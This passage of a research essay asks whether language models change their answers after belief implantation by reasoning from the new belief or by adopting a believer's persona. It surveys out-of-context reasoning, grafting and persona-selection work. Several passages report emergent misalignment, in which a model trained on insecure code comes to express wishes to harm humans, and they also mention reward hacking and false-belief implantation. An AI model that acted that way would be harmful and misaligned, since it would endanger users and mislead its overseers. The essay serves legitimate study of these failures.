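# Whether reasoning from a belief and adopting a believer persona are distinct mechanisms in language models

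## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When developers train such a model to treat a statement as true, its answers to other questions often change too. Researchers disagree about why. The model may have worked out what the new belief implies, or it may have begun to write as the sort of person who holds it. These could be two mechanisms, one mechanism described in two ways, or a blend.

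Suppose a developer trains a model to believe determinism, the thesis that earlier causes and the laws of nature fix every event, including human choices. The training material never mentions crime. When a user later describes a burglary and asks for a fair sentence, the model recommends eighteen months, whereas before training it recommended three years. "Belief" here means a stable tendency to treat a statement as true in answers, reasoning and action. The term does not imply that the model experiences anything.

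### What follows from determinism and what only goes with it

Some of the model's new views might be implied views, which follow from the belief together with stated further premises. Others might be associated views, which people who hold the belief tend to have although the belief does not lead to them. The shorter sentence looks like an implied view, but the argument for it is longer than it seems:

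1. Earlier causes determine every human choice (the trained belief).
2. A choice that earlier causes determine is not free (bridge premise).
3. People deserve punishment only for free choices (bridge premise).
4. So nobody deserves punishment.
5. Part of a normal sentence rests on desert alone, and no other reason for punishing would fill the gap (bridge premise).
6. So normal sentences should be milder.

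A bridge premise is an extra premise the argument needs to get from the belief to the implied view. Compatibilists, who hold that free will can exist in a deterministic world, reject one or another of these premises, and a majority of academic philosophers lean toward compatibilism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004), some compatibilists argue that determinism leaves people able to do otherwise in the sense that matters. Others grant that it removes this ability but deny that responsibility requires it. A model that believes in determinism and keeps recommending three years has therefore made no logical error, since it may be working from compatibilist premises.

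Philosophers who accept the argument as far as line 4 need not favour shorter prison sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains that these sceptics deny basic desert, the idea that a wrongdoer deserves blame just for having done the act, whatever good the blaming does. Denying it rules out retributive punishment but still allows sanctions that deter, rehabilitate or keep a dangerous person away from others. *Exploring Free Will Beliefs and Attitudes Towards Punishment*, a comparison of Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom, adds that the aim of preventing future harm can support severe restrictions, whereas proportionality limits retributive punishment. A determinist court might therefore hold a habitual burglar for longer. Determinism's implications for sentencing depend on premises like these, so an experimenter has to write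 them down before looking at the results.

Other changes would not follow from determinism. The trained model might start to describe itself as non-religious, express a taste for hard science fiction, or write in a drier tone. Determinism doesn't imply these traits, but people who write in favour of it may share them. Among academic philosophers, for instance, those who reject the kind of free will that determinism would rule out are less likely to believe in God.

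Leniency is a difficult case because it belongs on both lists. Walton, Kirkland and Bastian (2026), in *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries*, asked 8,917 people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how much the wrongdoers in ten short stories deserved punishment. Within countries, ratings were 0.11 points harsher for each standard deviation of free-will belief and 0.18 points harsher for each standard deviation of the importance of religion. Both effects are small and correlational. Still, a model that had only picked up the outlook of secular people would probably become more lenient too, without reasoning about what wrongdoers deserve.

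It is unclear whether rejecting free will makes people more lenient. *Does Watching a Play about the Teenage Brain Affect Attitudes* describes an experiment in which participants who read a short text rejecting free will recommended half the prison term that a control group did, but it also describes a later series of studies that found no such effect. Even if the belief doesn't cause leniency, the two could still be correlated in the text that models learn from.

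### Two routes from the belief to the sentence

The inference route is the hypothesis that a trained belief changes other answers because the model works out what the belief implies. For the burglary, the causal chain would run:

*training on determinism → the model treats determinism as true → it combines this with bridge premises it already accepts → desert drops out as a reason to punish → milder sentence*

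The alternative starts from how language models learn. In pre-training, the long first phase, a network adjusts its internal weights to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of books, articles, code and web pages. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that predicting a politician's speech or a forum argument well requires some model of who is talking. A persona is the set of traits, views and style that a model attributes to the speaker whose text it is producing. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, link a persona to what stays the same across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have a single persona if their values stay consistent. Because of this stability, a guess about the speaker makes the next sentence easier to predict.

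The persona route is the hypothesis that a trained belief changes other answers because the model speaks as someone who holds the belief. Its chain passes through the typical holder, the kind of person who most often asserts the belief in the training text:

*training on determinism → the model attributes to its speaker the profile of a typical determinist → that person's other views come along → milder sentence*

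This chain contains no bridge premise. If most determinists in the training text had been stern about crime, the same process would have produced a longer prison sentence.

Both routes are plausible. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) gave a standard questionnaire on moral values to 15 models while they played different characters, and their moral judgements changed with the character. So a change of persona can change moral answers without any new belief about the world. For reasoning from a belief, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model to believe that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). They then asked it questions such as how much a bakery should budget for equipment maintenance, since hotter ovens would wear out sooner. Models trained on this and other false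 facts often gave estimates that fitted those facts. Imitation of a believer is a strained explanation for this result, because there is no obvious social type who believes cakes should be baked at 450°F and has settled opinions about maintenance budgets.

Determinism is a harder case because people have already written about its implications. Spinoza, the trial lawyer Clarence Darrow and the psychologist B. F. Skinner all defended forms of scepticism about moral responsibility, and contemporary sceptics argue at length against retribution. People often write about what their beliefs imply, and models learn to predict that writing. A model that imitates determinists will therefore reproduce many conclusions that a model reasoning from determinism would reach by itself. Both models would be expected to favour a milder criminal sentence, so that result alone does not distinguish imitation from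 reasoning.

### How researchers implant a belief and look for it

Pre-training produces a network that can continue almost any text. Developers then train it further on a smaller, selected set of data. This is called fine-tuning. To make a chatbot, they use dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and reinforce the replies they prefer, such as helpful and accurate ones.

Synthetic document fine-tuning is the main technique for implanting a belief. In Slocum and colleagues' version, the researchers first write a description of a world in which the chosen claim is true. A language model then lists types of document that this world would contain (textbooks, news reports, academic papers), proposes ideas for each type, and writes and revises the documents. The researchers fine-tune the target model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages, and a marker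 at the start of each synthetic document, reduce the model's tendency to bring up the implanted claim in unrelated conversations. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 documents for one set of claims.

In this recipe, the description of the imagined world normally includes the claim's likely implications. If the documents about determinism mention that courts have grown more lenient, the model learns leniency directly from them, and any shorter prison sentences it gives are not evidence for either route.

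The technique relies on out-of-context reasoning, in which a model answers questions using facts that it learned in training and that are not in the prompt. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues recount, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German, even though its training included no German replies to copy.

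Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In the best-known case, a model trained to write insecure code then expressed a wish to harm humans. Nothing about insecure code implies that harming humans is good. The two are connected mainly through the sort of character who might do both, so the finding has become a standard example in support of persona-based explanations. Other kinds of narrow training can have broader effects without producing emergent misalignment. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained models on reactions to everyday events, each written from one belief about the self, such as being incapable. The belief carried over to kinds of question not used in training, but at most 0.1% of the models' answers on a test for emergent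 misalignment were misaligned, compared with 8.9–17.4% for models known to show the effect.

Two further tools examine the model's internal activity. One is a truth probe, a simple classifier that uses this activity to predict whether the model represents a statement as true. Slocum and colleagues trained theirs on statements from general knowledge and then applied it to implanted claims. Except for the most outlandish claims, the probe tended to label the implanted falsehood true and the real fact false. But it gave much the same result when the prompt forcefully instructed the model to accept the claim, and models under such an instruction often abandoned the claim when challenged. A "true" label may therefore mean only that the model is going along with the claim.

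Steering tests whether a direction, which is a pattern across many of the network's units, affects a model's behaviour. Researchers add the direction to the model's internal activity, or remove it, and see how behaviour changes. Marks and colleagues cite work in which researchers injected patterns that respond to sarcasm in human writing, and the Assistant became sarcastic. Correlation alone does not show that a direction has a causal role. *Social Priors* (2026) implanted beliefs about what a model's users are like and found persona directions that tracked those beliefs but did not causally explain them.

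### What "distinct mechanism" could mean

Much of the disagreement turns on the word "distinct", which can refer to behaviour, to computation or to parts of the network.

The routes are distinct in behaviour if they would lead to different answers to some question. Wu and colleagues tested their own results against three possibilities. If training had only linked certain wordings, the models' other answers should have changed in no particular direction. If it had instilled a gloomy or cheerful register, all the negative or all the positive beliefs should have risen together. If it had instilled the belief, that belief should have risen more than the rest. In ten models, the trained belief gained 14 to 24 percentage points on kinds of question not used in training, and for five of the six beliefs, the trained belief gained more than any other. This counts against register as a complete explanation.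 It does not show whether the models inferred their answers from the belief or adopted a persona, because a belief about oneself is already part of a persona.

Distinctness in computation concerns the steps that lead to the answer. *R²A* (2026), a paper on making models follow a specified persona, divides the process into selecting a persona and realising it. In simplified form:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(z | question) × P(answer | question, z)

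Here z stands for a possible speaker, and the sum runs over all possible speakers. On the persona route, training changes the first factor, giving determinists more weight. On the inference route, training changes the second factor, which describes how a given speaker answers, while the mix of speakers can stay the same. A change in either factor can produce the same eighteen-month sentence, so the sentence alone cannot show which factor changed. The formula is also compatible with the persona selection model, in which the Assistant is itself a character that the network simulates, because a speaker in the sum may reason.

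*R²A* presents its formula as a description of function and does not require separate modules for the two factors. If there were separate modules, the two routes would use different parts of the model. The classic evidence for such a separation comes from neuropsychology, where damage to one area of the brain removes one ability and spares another. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) applied this kind of method to language models and reports that registering emotion and sorting it into categories are dissociable in them. A comparable result here would be an intervention that removed the model's secular tone but left its argument about desert intact.

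Two mechanisms can be distinct in one of these senses but not in another. Different computations can run on the same units, and computations in separate units can give the same answers to every question anyone asks. An argument that the mechanisms are not distinct may therefore be right about the parts of the network they use but wrong about the behaviour they produce.

### Why the answer matters

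Slocum and colleagues suggest that control over a model's factual beliefs could become a tool for AI safety, but note that they studied only isolated facts and that many applications would need larger belief systems or moral ones. In those applications, the mechanism affects how a developer can forecast the side effects of a new belief. If the model mostly reasons from the belief, the developer can work out what follows from it. If the model mostly adopts the persona of a believer, the developer has to ask who tends to hold the belief, and should expect changes in tone, politics or religion that can't be inferred from the belief itself.

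An implanted belief can also fail to have its intended effect. *Shallow Beliefs* describes a model implanted with the belief that people had come to see reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a scoring rule, as helpful for alignment. A model that reasoned from this belief would have had less cause to treat its own reward hacking as a sign of bad character. But the belief did not protect the model from emergent misalignment when later training rewarded the hacking.

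The result is most likely to be misread when it looks like a moral discovery. Someone who sees the burglar's sentence fall from three years to eighteen months may report that determinism, thought through, favours leniency. That is a fair summary if the model reasoned from determinism to the shorter sentence, provided the report also states the bridge premises. But if the model adopted the persona of a determinist, the experiment measured the opinions of people who write about determinism, and the result would have been different if other people had written about it.

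## The view that belief and persona are two mechanisms

Reasoning from a belief and adopting a persona could be distinct mechanisms if a model stores claims about the world separately from information about the speaker. Training on determinism would then change a stored claim and could leave the information about the speaker unchanged. Personas may still often affect answers on this view, which requires only that a belief can change other answers without going through a persona.

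### Three arguments for separateness

When a model reasons from a belief, its conclusion depends on its premises. Suppose one copy of a model learns that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, and another learns that it is Scala. Asked who created Kevin's favourite language, the first should name Guido van Rossum and the second Martin Odersky. The copies can have the same politics, tone and personality, so a description of the speaker does not explain why their answers differ. An experimenter could run a similar test for determinism by reversing one premise in the prompt that links determinism to the recommended sentence, leaving the speaker's profile unchanged, and checking whether the recommendation reverses too. A reversal would be easier to explain if the persona were a character who reasons than if it were just a set of opinions that tend to occur together.

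A fact that a model has learned about the world should also carry over to every character it voices, whereas a dry tone should stay with the character who has it. If a model has learned that cakes bake at 450°F, it should use that temperature whether it is writing as a recipe writer, a bakery's accountant or the villain of a kitchen thriller. Marks and colleagues defend a persona-based account, but they too list factual knowledge and logical reasoning among the things that accurate prediction requires. For example, a model needs to multiply to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, whoever is writing the solution.

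However, characters can be ignorant, which makes this argument harder to test. In a realistic story, a medieval physician recommends bleeding and the patient gets worse, so the medical facts affect the plot without appearing in the physician's speech. An experimenter also has to allow for lucky guesses. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of scenes that differ in a fact, such as an object's location. It measures how often a character's replies use the fact from their own scene and subtracts how often the replies use the fact from the other scene. The same subtraction would work for trained beliefs, using two copies of a model that had learned opposite facts.

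The remaining argument is that a model can report what a believer would say without asserting it, just as a person can explain what an astrologer would predict for a Leo while thinking it nonsense. In an example from Marks and colleagues, Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. The base model (one that has had only pre-training) continues the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. To do so, it has to treat the rivalry as true in the story and as something Linda doesn't know. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds some evidence from inside the network. Training a model to speak as a character with the false beliefs of an earlier era changed its statements but barely changed its internal representation of their truth. A critic could reply that the facts of Linda's story belong to its narrator, who is also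 a persona.

### Pangolin, the assistant that answers in German

These arguments are about what a separate store of claims would make possible. The evidence that models have something like one comes mainly from out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) explains that such reasoning may happen during training or in a forward pass, a single run of the network from its input to the next piece of text.

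The Pangolin experiment comes from Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, who wanted to know whether a model could pass a test that it had only read about. They worked with GPT-3 and LLaMA-1, which are now several generations old. The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers invented seven chatbots and gave each a task. Besides the German-speaking Pangolin, they included Aardvark, which responds to the name of a country with its international calling code.
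2. They fine-tuned the model on descriptions of the chatbots, without any examples of these seven tasks.
3. They gave the model a chatbot's name and a question, and checked whether it performed the right task.

After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before training, a difference the researchers attributed to noise. Training on 300 paraphrases instead raised accuracy to 17%. Even the smallest models learned to recite the descriptions, but they improved less at acting on them. When the wording varied, the model apparently learned something closer to a usable fact instead of just memorizing one sentence.

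A harder version left the chatbot's name out of the prompt and referred only to "Latent's AI assistant". The model had to combine the fact that the company Latent makes Pangolin with the fact, from a separate document, that Pangolin answers in German. The best model scored only 9% across all seven tasks. But with one prompt, GPT-3 models answered in German on most test questions, which is hard to explain unless they combined the two facts.

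Berglund and colleagues also tested what GPT-3 does when sources disagree. Two fictitious news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot, and unattributed text in the training data agreed with one outlet more often than with the other. When the text agreed with the more reliable outlet in at least 75% of cases, GPT-3 gave that outlet's description of new chatbots at least 92% of the time. This looks like weighing testimony, but since GPT-3 only had to recall a description, it could also have been predicting what unattributed text tends to say.

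The final experiment used reinforcement learning to train LLaMA-7B, rewarding positive film reviews and giving a much larger reward for any answer in German. After 500 training steps, a model already trained on documents about Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time. A control model, whose documents left Pangolin out, never found the larger reward. The trained fact was therefore useful for a purpose that none of the descriptions mentioned.

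### Working out a fact that no document states

Berglund and colleagues stated the facts to their models directly, whereas Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, supplied only scattered evidence. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and direction between known cities and a place called "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added noise to the distances, so a model had to combine many statements to work out that City 50337 was Paris.

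Ten fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. When asked to choose a common local food from a list whose wrong options came from neighbouring countries, they gave the correct food a probability of 57%. The food question takes an extra step, because a model has to identify the country before it can recall what people eat there.

In another task, the models were trained on individual inputs and outputs of hidden functions such as *x* + 14. They could usually write the definitions of the simpler functions and compute their inverses. They were much worse at composing two learned functions, beating the baseline by only 6 percentage points. In a further task, the training data contained single coin flips, and the models had to infer whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least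 122 flips, so no single document could have revealed the answer. The researchers correctly classified 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models using the probabilities the models gave.

When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training documents in the prompt instead of training on them, GPT-3.5 did worse. They conclude that the models probably worked out the hidden fact during training rather than when asked about it. Reasoning from an implanted belief may work the same way, with some of it happening before any user asks about a burglar.

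These tasks appeal to proponents of the separateness view mainly because there is no type of person who believes, for example, that City 50337 is Paris and has other opinions that go with that belief. The training data consisted of exchanges with an assistant, so a defender of the persona explanation could describe the Assistant as a character who knows where City 50337 is. But that description doesn't explain how the model identified the city as Paris from a list of distances.

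### How far two-step inference now reaches

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested the combining step more strictly. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked which city Russ's spouse was born in. The training data included worked examples for 450 such chains of facts, but only the separate facts for the other 243.

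The models recalled the separate facts perfectly, and did well on the combined question when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer at once, they did no better than chance unless the two facts had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The researchers suggest that sharing a document helps because training on both facts together can link Russ directly to Showing, without going through Hay. Documents that describe an implanted belief together with its consequences could create similar direct links.

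The results also improved when one of the facts came from pre-training. For example, Llama 3 8B learned the favourite programming languages of fictional people, then had to answer questions that combined this with facts it already knew about those languages. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly without written reasoning. It could give only about 65% of the pretrained facts when asked directly, which limited its score.

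Balesni and colleagues suspect that the middle step is the obstacle. A network may represent "Hay" one way when it produces the name and another way when it looks up a fact about Hay. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, offer some support for this. In their tests, a standard transformer, the usual design for language models, answered almost no two-step questions whose middle entity had never appeared in a two-step training example. They also built networks that feed the middle entity back in as if it were a new input. Two of the three variants answered such questions almost perfectly when training targeted only the final answer. When Zhang and Chen trained the network to predict every piece of text, as developers train real language models, accuracy rose at first and then declined.

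Ordinary pre-training also produces this ability late. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that most models stayed near random guessing on a simple two-step question about a birth year. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), trained on a trillion pieces of text, reached about 50%, and most of their advantage vanished when the prompt also contained background text. The ability also depends on the kind of fact. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, excludes questions that a model could answer from words that had appeared together in training. On the remaining questions, the best models could combine two facts in 80% of cases when the middle step was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year.

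Larger and more recent models can do considerably more reasoning without writing it out. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, measured this ability. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about three minutes, and the length of task that frontier models could complete at that rate had doubled roughly every year since 2019. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra can answer some questions that require chaining four or five facts. These gains mostly involve facts from pre-training, so it is still unclear whether the newest models can combine two facts that they learned separately in fine-tuning.

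An implanted belief in determinism is closer to the favourable case, because the belief is new but the bridge premises come from pre-training. But the argument about the burglar needs several of those premises, so a small model would probably have to write it out. Inference would be an unlikely explanation if a small model changed the burglar's sentence without written reasoning and the change depended on a bridge premise learned from separate fine-tuning documents.

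### Moving a belief from one checkpoint to another

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model at some stage of its training. If a belief and the assistant persona are separate, it should be possible to train the belief into an early checkpoint, before the model has become an assistant, and add it to a later one. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, did this with a method they call grafting. They fine-tune the base model on synthetic documents, record how its weights change, and add that change to the finished assistant:

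grafted model = assistant's weights + (base weights after the documents − base weights before them)

Nutter and colleagues tested the method on five false claims with the model Qwen3-14B. On a 100-point scale of belief in the claims, the unmodified assistant scored 10, the grafted one 82, and an assistant fine-tuned directly on the documents 93. The grafted assistant lost much less of its general ability than the fine-tuned one. They conclude that the knowledge is "largely orthogonal" to what post-training (the later training that makes a model into an assistant) changes.

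Grafting shows that a belief can form without the trained Assistant and still affect the Assistant's answers. It does not show that the belief can form without any persona, because a base model already represents many kinds of speaker, and training on the documents could have changed which of them it favours.

Two of the paper's other results make the stronger conclusion doubtful. Nutter and colleagues also grafted behavioural tendencies, such as promoting animal welfare, which look more like traits of a character than facts about the world. These transferred too, although often more weakly. They also grafted emergent misalignment, the standard example of a persona effect, by training the base model on bad medical advice. When they added the resulting weight change to the assistant at normal strength, only 0.13% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 15% after direct fine-tuning. Multiplying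 that change by three raised the rate to 15.8%.

The need for extra strength is more likely due to the format of the training data than to a difference between personas and beliefs. The medical advice came as conversations and the false claims as documents, and Nutter and colleagues report the same need for other conversational data. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to graft a persona using documents and a plain fact using conversations.

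In the experiments, direct fine-tuning on synthetic documents also made assistants more likely to treat fictional things as real. One set of Qwen3-14B models gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real after this training, compared with 25% after grafting and 1% before any change. Some changes in unrelated answers may therefore come from damage caused by the training method, rather than from inference or a new persona.

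### Whether facts about an assistant are facts about a character

Every description in the Pangolin experiment is about how an assistant behaves, so Marks and colleagues treat the result as evidence for the persona selection model. On their account, post-training and documents that describe the Assistant both provide evidence about the Assistant's character. The model learns from the documents that the character speaks German, so it predicts German text. *Story Imprinting* (2026) extends the point to stories about people, such as one in which a helpful man called Alex starts talking about bees whenever his friend tells him not to do something. The paper reports that assistants absorb traits from human characters who resemble them, so a text can alter the Assistant without mentioning AI.

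This is a good objection to using Pangolin as evidence against personas, but the experiment still requires inference. When the prompt mentions only Latent's assistant, the model has to connect the company to Pangolin and Pangolin to German. The persona account explains why the model would act on the conclusion, but the model has to reach it by combining facts, just as it does to answer a question about Russ's spouse.

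Models also generalise from facts that involve no speaker, as the hidden city, the functions and the coins show. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, uses a simpler task. It tests whether a model can evaluate *a* < *c* when abstract statements such as *a* < *b* and *b* < *c* appear only in training. These relations don't describe anyone's character. Even if training produces some of these effects by adding a fixed steering direction, that direction need not represent a speaker.

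Further evidence comes from *Negation Neglect*, which, according to Evans's summary, found that fine-tuning a model on documents that flag a claim as false can make the model believe it. If the model learned beliefs by copying the author's outlook, it should have learned to reject the claim, so the belief evidently did not come from the author's stated opinion. But a model that overlooks the words "this is false" is not reasoning carefully from what it reads either, and may simply have learned to associate the words of the claim.

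Together, the speaker-free experiments provide strong evidence that models can combine claims without relying on a believer's profile. They provide less evidence about how often models do so when such a profile is available, as it is for determinism.

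## The view that models reason by simulating a believer

The rival simulator view holds that a language model predicts text by modelling the speakers and processes that produce it. If a belief has a typical holder, as determinism does, the model's other answers would then come from imitating that person. Supporters of this view can accept that models reason, but they attribute the reasoning to a character, such as a determinist who argues for milder criminal sentences.

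### From simulators to an Assistant character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, credit the 2022 idea behind this view to the pseudonymous writer janus. It distinguishes the simulator, the trained network that generates text piece by piece, from the simulacra, the characters that appear in the text. The same network can write a judge in one document and a burglar in the next without sharing either character's aims.

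Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, used a simple experiment to show how such characters could arise. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believed one set of statements, B-type authors believed another, and O-type authors believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labelling the authors. Most of the articles that the network then generated kept to one set of beliefs, with 31% fitting an A-type author and 33% a B-type author. The remaining 36% fitted only an O-type author. A simple classifier identified the author's type from the network's activity partway through an article with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting activity to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

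The statements came in random lists with no argument connecting them, so the only link between an early statement and a later one was their shared author. The experiment therefore demonstrates the persona route on its own, though in a toy world where the model could not infer one statement from the content of another.

Real text also contains arguments, and Andreas considers a writer who is about to give the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue the text plausibly, a model has to predict what else such a writer would think. Hardly anyone has argued in print that rutabagas are sentient, so the model cannot rely on recorded opinions and would have to construct a believer by inferring their other views from this one.

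Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect a language model as a whole to hold beliefs, and that beliefs exist only for the individual speakers it models. This conflicts with the idea that a model has a separate store of claims about the world. One piece of evidence comes from questions that people online often get wrong. A GPT-3 model answered truthfully about 38% of the time with a standard prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and under 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The speaker clearly affects how truthful the answers are, but the model could only answer correctly as the professor because it had learned the correct answers somewhere, which is what defenders of a separate store would expect.

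Shanahan and colleagues argue that a model keeps many possible characters open and narrows the range as a conversation continues. They compare it to a player in a game of twenty questions who never chooses an object. If a user asks a chatbot playing the game to reveal its object, and then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers.

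Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models. Marks and colleagues, who claim no originality for the general idea, apply it to finished chatbots. Their persona selection model makes four claims:

1. Pre-training teaches a network a distribution over personas, including many possible versions of the Assistant (helpful, rude, manipulative).
2. Each example in post-training acts as evidence. Versions of the Assistant that would have given the trained reply gain weight, and versions that would have replied differently lose it.
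3. The result is still a distribution, so the conversation can affect which version appears.
4. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves.

The model allows post-training to teach new skills, and it does not require the Assistant to be one consistent character.

### Fine-tuning as evidence about the speaker

These claims become arithmetic once the training data enter the earlier formula for possible speakers:

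p(y | x, D) = Σ_z p(z | D) × p(y | x, z)

Here y is the answer, x the question, z a kind of author, and D the training data. This version leaves out anything the question might reveal about the author. By Bayes' rule, the new weight on each kind of author is proportional to its old weight multiplied by the probability that such an author would have written the training data.

Suppose that 10% of authors are determinists. They assert determinism with probability 0.8, and other authors assert it with probability 0.05. After the model trains on a single assertion of determinism, the determinists' weight is:

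(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.08 / 0.125 = 0.64

Now take a view that has nothing to do with determinism, such as a liking for hard science fiction, and suppose that 50% of determinists and 20% of other authors hold it. The probability that the model expresses this view changes as follows:

- Before training: 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.23
- After training: 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 0.2 ≈ 0.39

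The rate rises from 23% to 39% without any inference from determinism in the calculation. A second, independent assertion by the same author would raise the determinists' weight to about 0.97 and the rate to 49%. Further assertions could not raise the rate above 50%, which is the rate among determinists.

The example treats all the training text as the work of one author, but synthetic document fine-tuning imitates many kinds of writer. Textbook writers and reporters do not all share one philosophical view, so if all the documents take determinism for granted, the likelier explanation is that people in this world regard the question as settled. A model that drew this conclusion would update its beliefs about the world, but might hardly change its picture of the Assistant.

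### Emergent misalignment as a change of character

Emergent misalignment persuaded many observers to take personas seriously. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, in the experiment on insecure code.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment with four models and added controls trained on secure code. They asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times each and had GPT-4o score the answers' alignment from 0 to 100.

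| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered every score by at least 25 points. Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the two Qwen scores, by 11 and 5 points, so some of the drop in those models probably comes from fine-tuning in general.

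Marks and colleagues explain the effect by considering who would slip a vulnerability into code for someone who had not asked for one. A malicious, subversive or sarcastic person is more likely to do it than a competent and honest one, so training gives these traits more weight, and they show up in other conversations. The same reasoning applies to a model that was trained to use archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states. Bird names don't imply a number of states, but a nineteenth-century writer would use both those names and that number. Marks and colleagues also cite a direction in GPT-4o's internal activity that is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Researchers can strengthen or weaken the misalignment by steering with it.

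A commenter on the post objected that the persona selection model could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, the commenter argued, so the theory would also have fit a language model that stayed harmless after the training. One of the post's writers replied that the examples look worse than careless, estimating that about a sixth of them give every user full access to a file or folder for no apparent reason. The writer added that the theory only has to predict more malice than before training, and that malicious answers remain fairly rare even in the affected models.

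The formula helps explain why they disagreed. Suppose that 1% of authors are malicious and write insecure code 50% of the time, while everyone else writes it 10% of the time. One insecure example raises the malicious share to about 5%, which fits the commenter's argument, but three examples from the same author raise it to 56%. The predicted amount of misalignment therefore depends heavily on how much evidence each example provides, which the persona selection model does not specify. This makes it reasonable for the commenter to ask for predictions in advance, although even the commenter found the bird names hard to explain away.

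### Why requesting the bad behaviour limits its spread

In 2025, Wichers et al. and Tan et al. described inoculation prompting, a way to reduce emergent misalignment. The developer keeps the insecure code in the training data but changes the user's request to ask for it explicitly. According to Marks et al., a model trained this way no longer becomes broadly misaligned. They compare it to a child who plays a bully in a school play. Praise for the performance encourages the child to act, but it doesn't encourage bullying the way praise for real bullying would.

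In the formula, the request changes how well the examples distinguish between authors. When a user asks for insecure code, helpful and malicious authors would both supply it, so the malicious author gains little or no weight. This supports the persona explanation, because if training merely strengthened a general habit of producing harmful text, the same code should have had much the same effect under either request.

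However, the request may also limit the spread simply because it shifts the model's internal activity away from its default state. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained two small models on four behaviours, such as flattering users or mentioning goblins, each under 15 different system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation). Before training, they measured the size of this shift for each prompt. The larger the shift, the more the learned behaviour tended to stay confined to that prompt, with correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

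They also tested this by intervening on one "playful" prompt. They first trained the model to respond under that prompt as it would by default, which moved its internal activity under the prompt much closer to the default. When they then trained the model to flatter users under the same prompt, the flattery spread much more to other prompts. The gap between the rate of flattery under the training prompt and the average rate under other prompts fell from 26 points to under 6.

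Zhao and colleagues interpret the distance as a distance between personas. In their view, training near the default persona changes something that all the model's characters share, while training far from it changes only a local character. But the measure averages internal activity under a given prompt, so it would also pick up differences unrelated to character. An inoculation prompt might work because it makes the behaviour innocent, or because it makes the training conversations unlike ordinary ones. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by comparing prompts that are equally far from the default, only some of which make the behaviour innocent.

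### Where the conditioning account falls short

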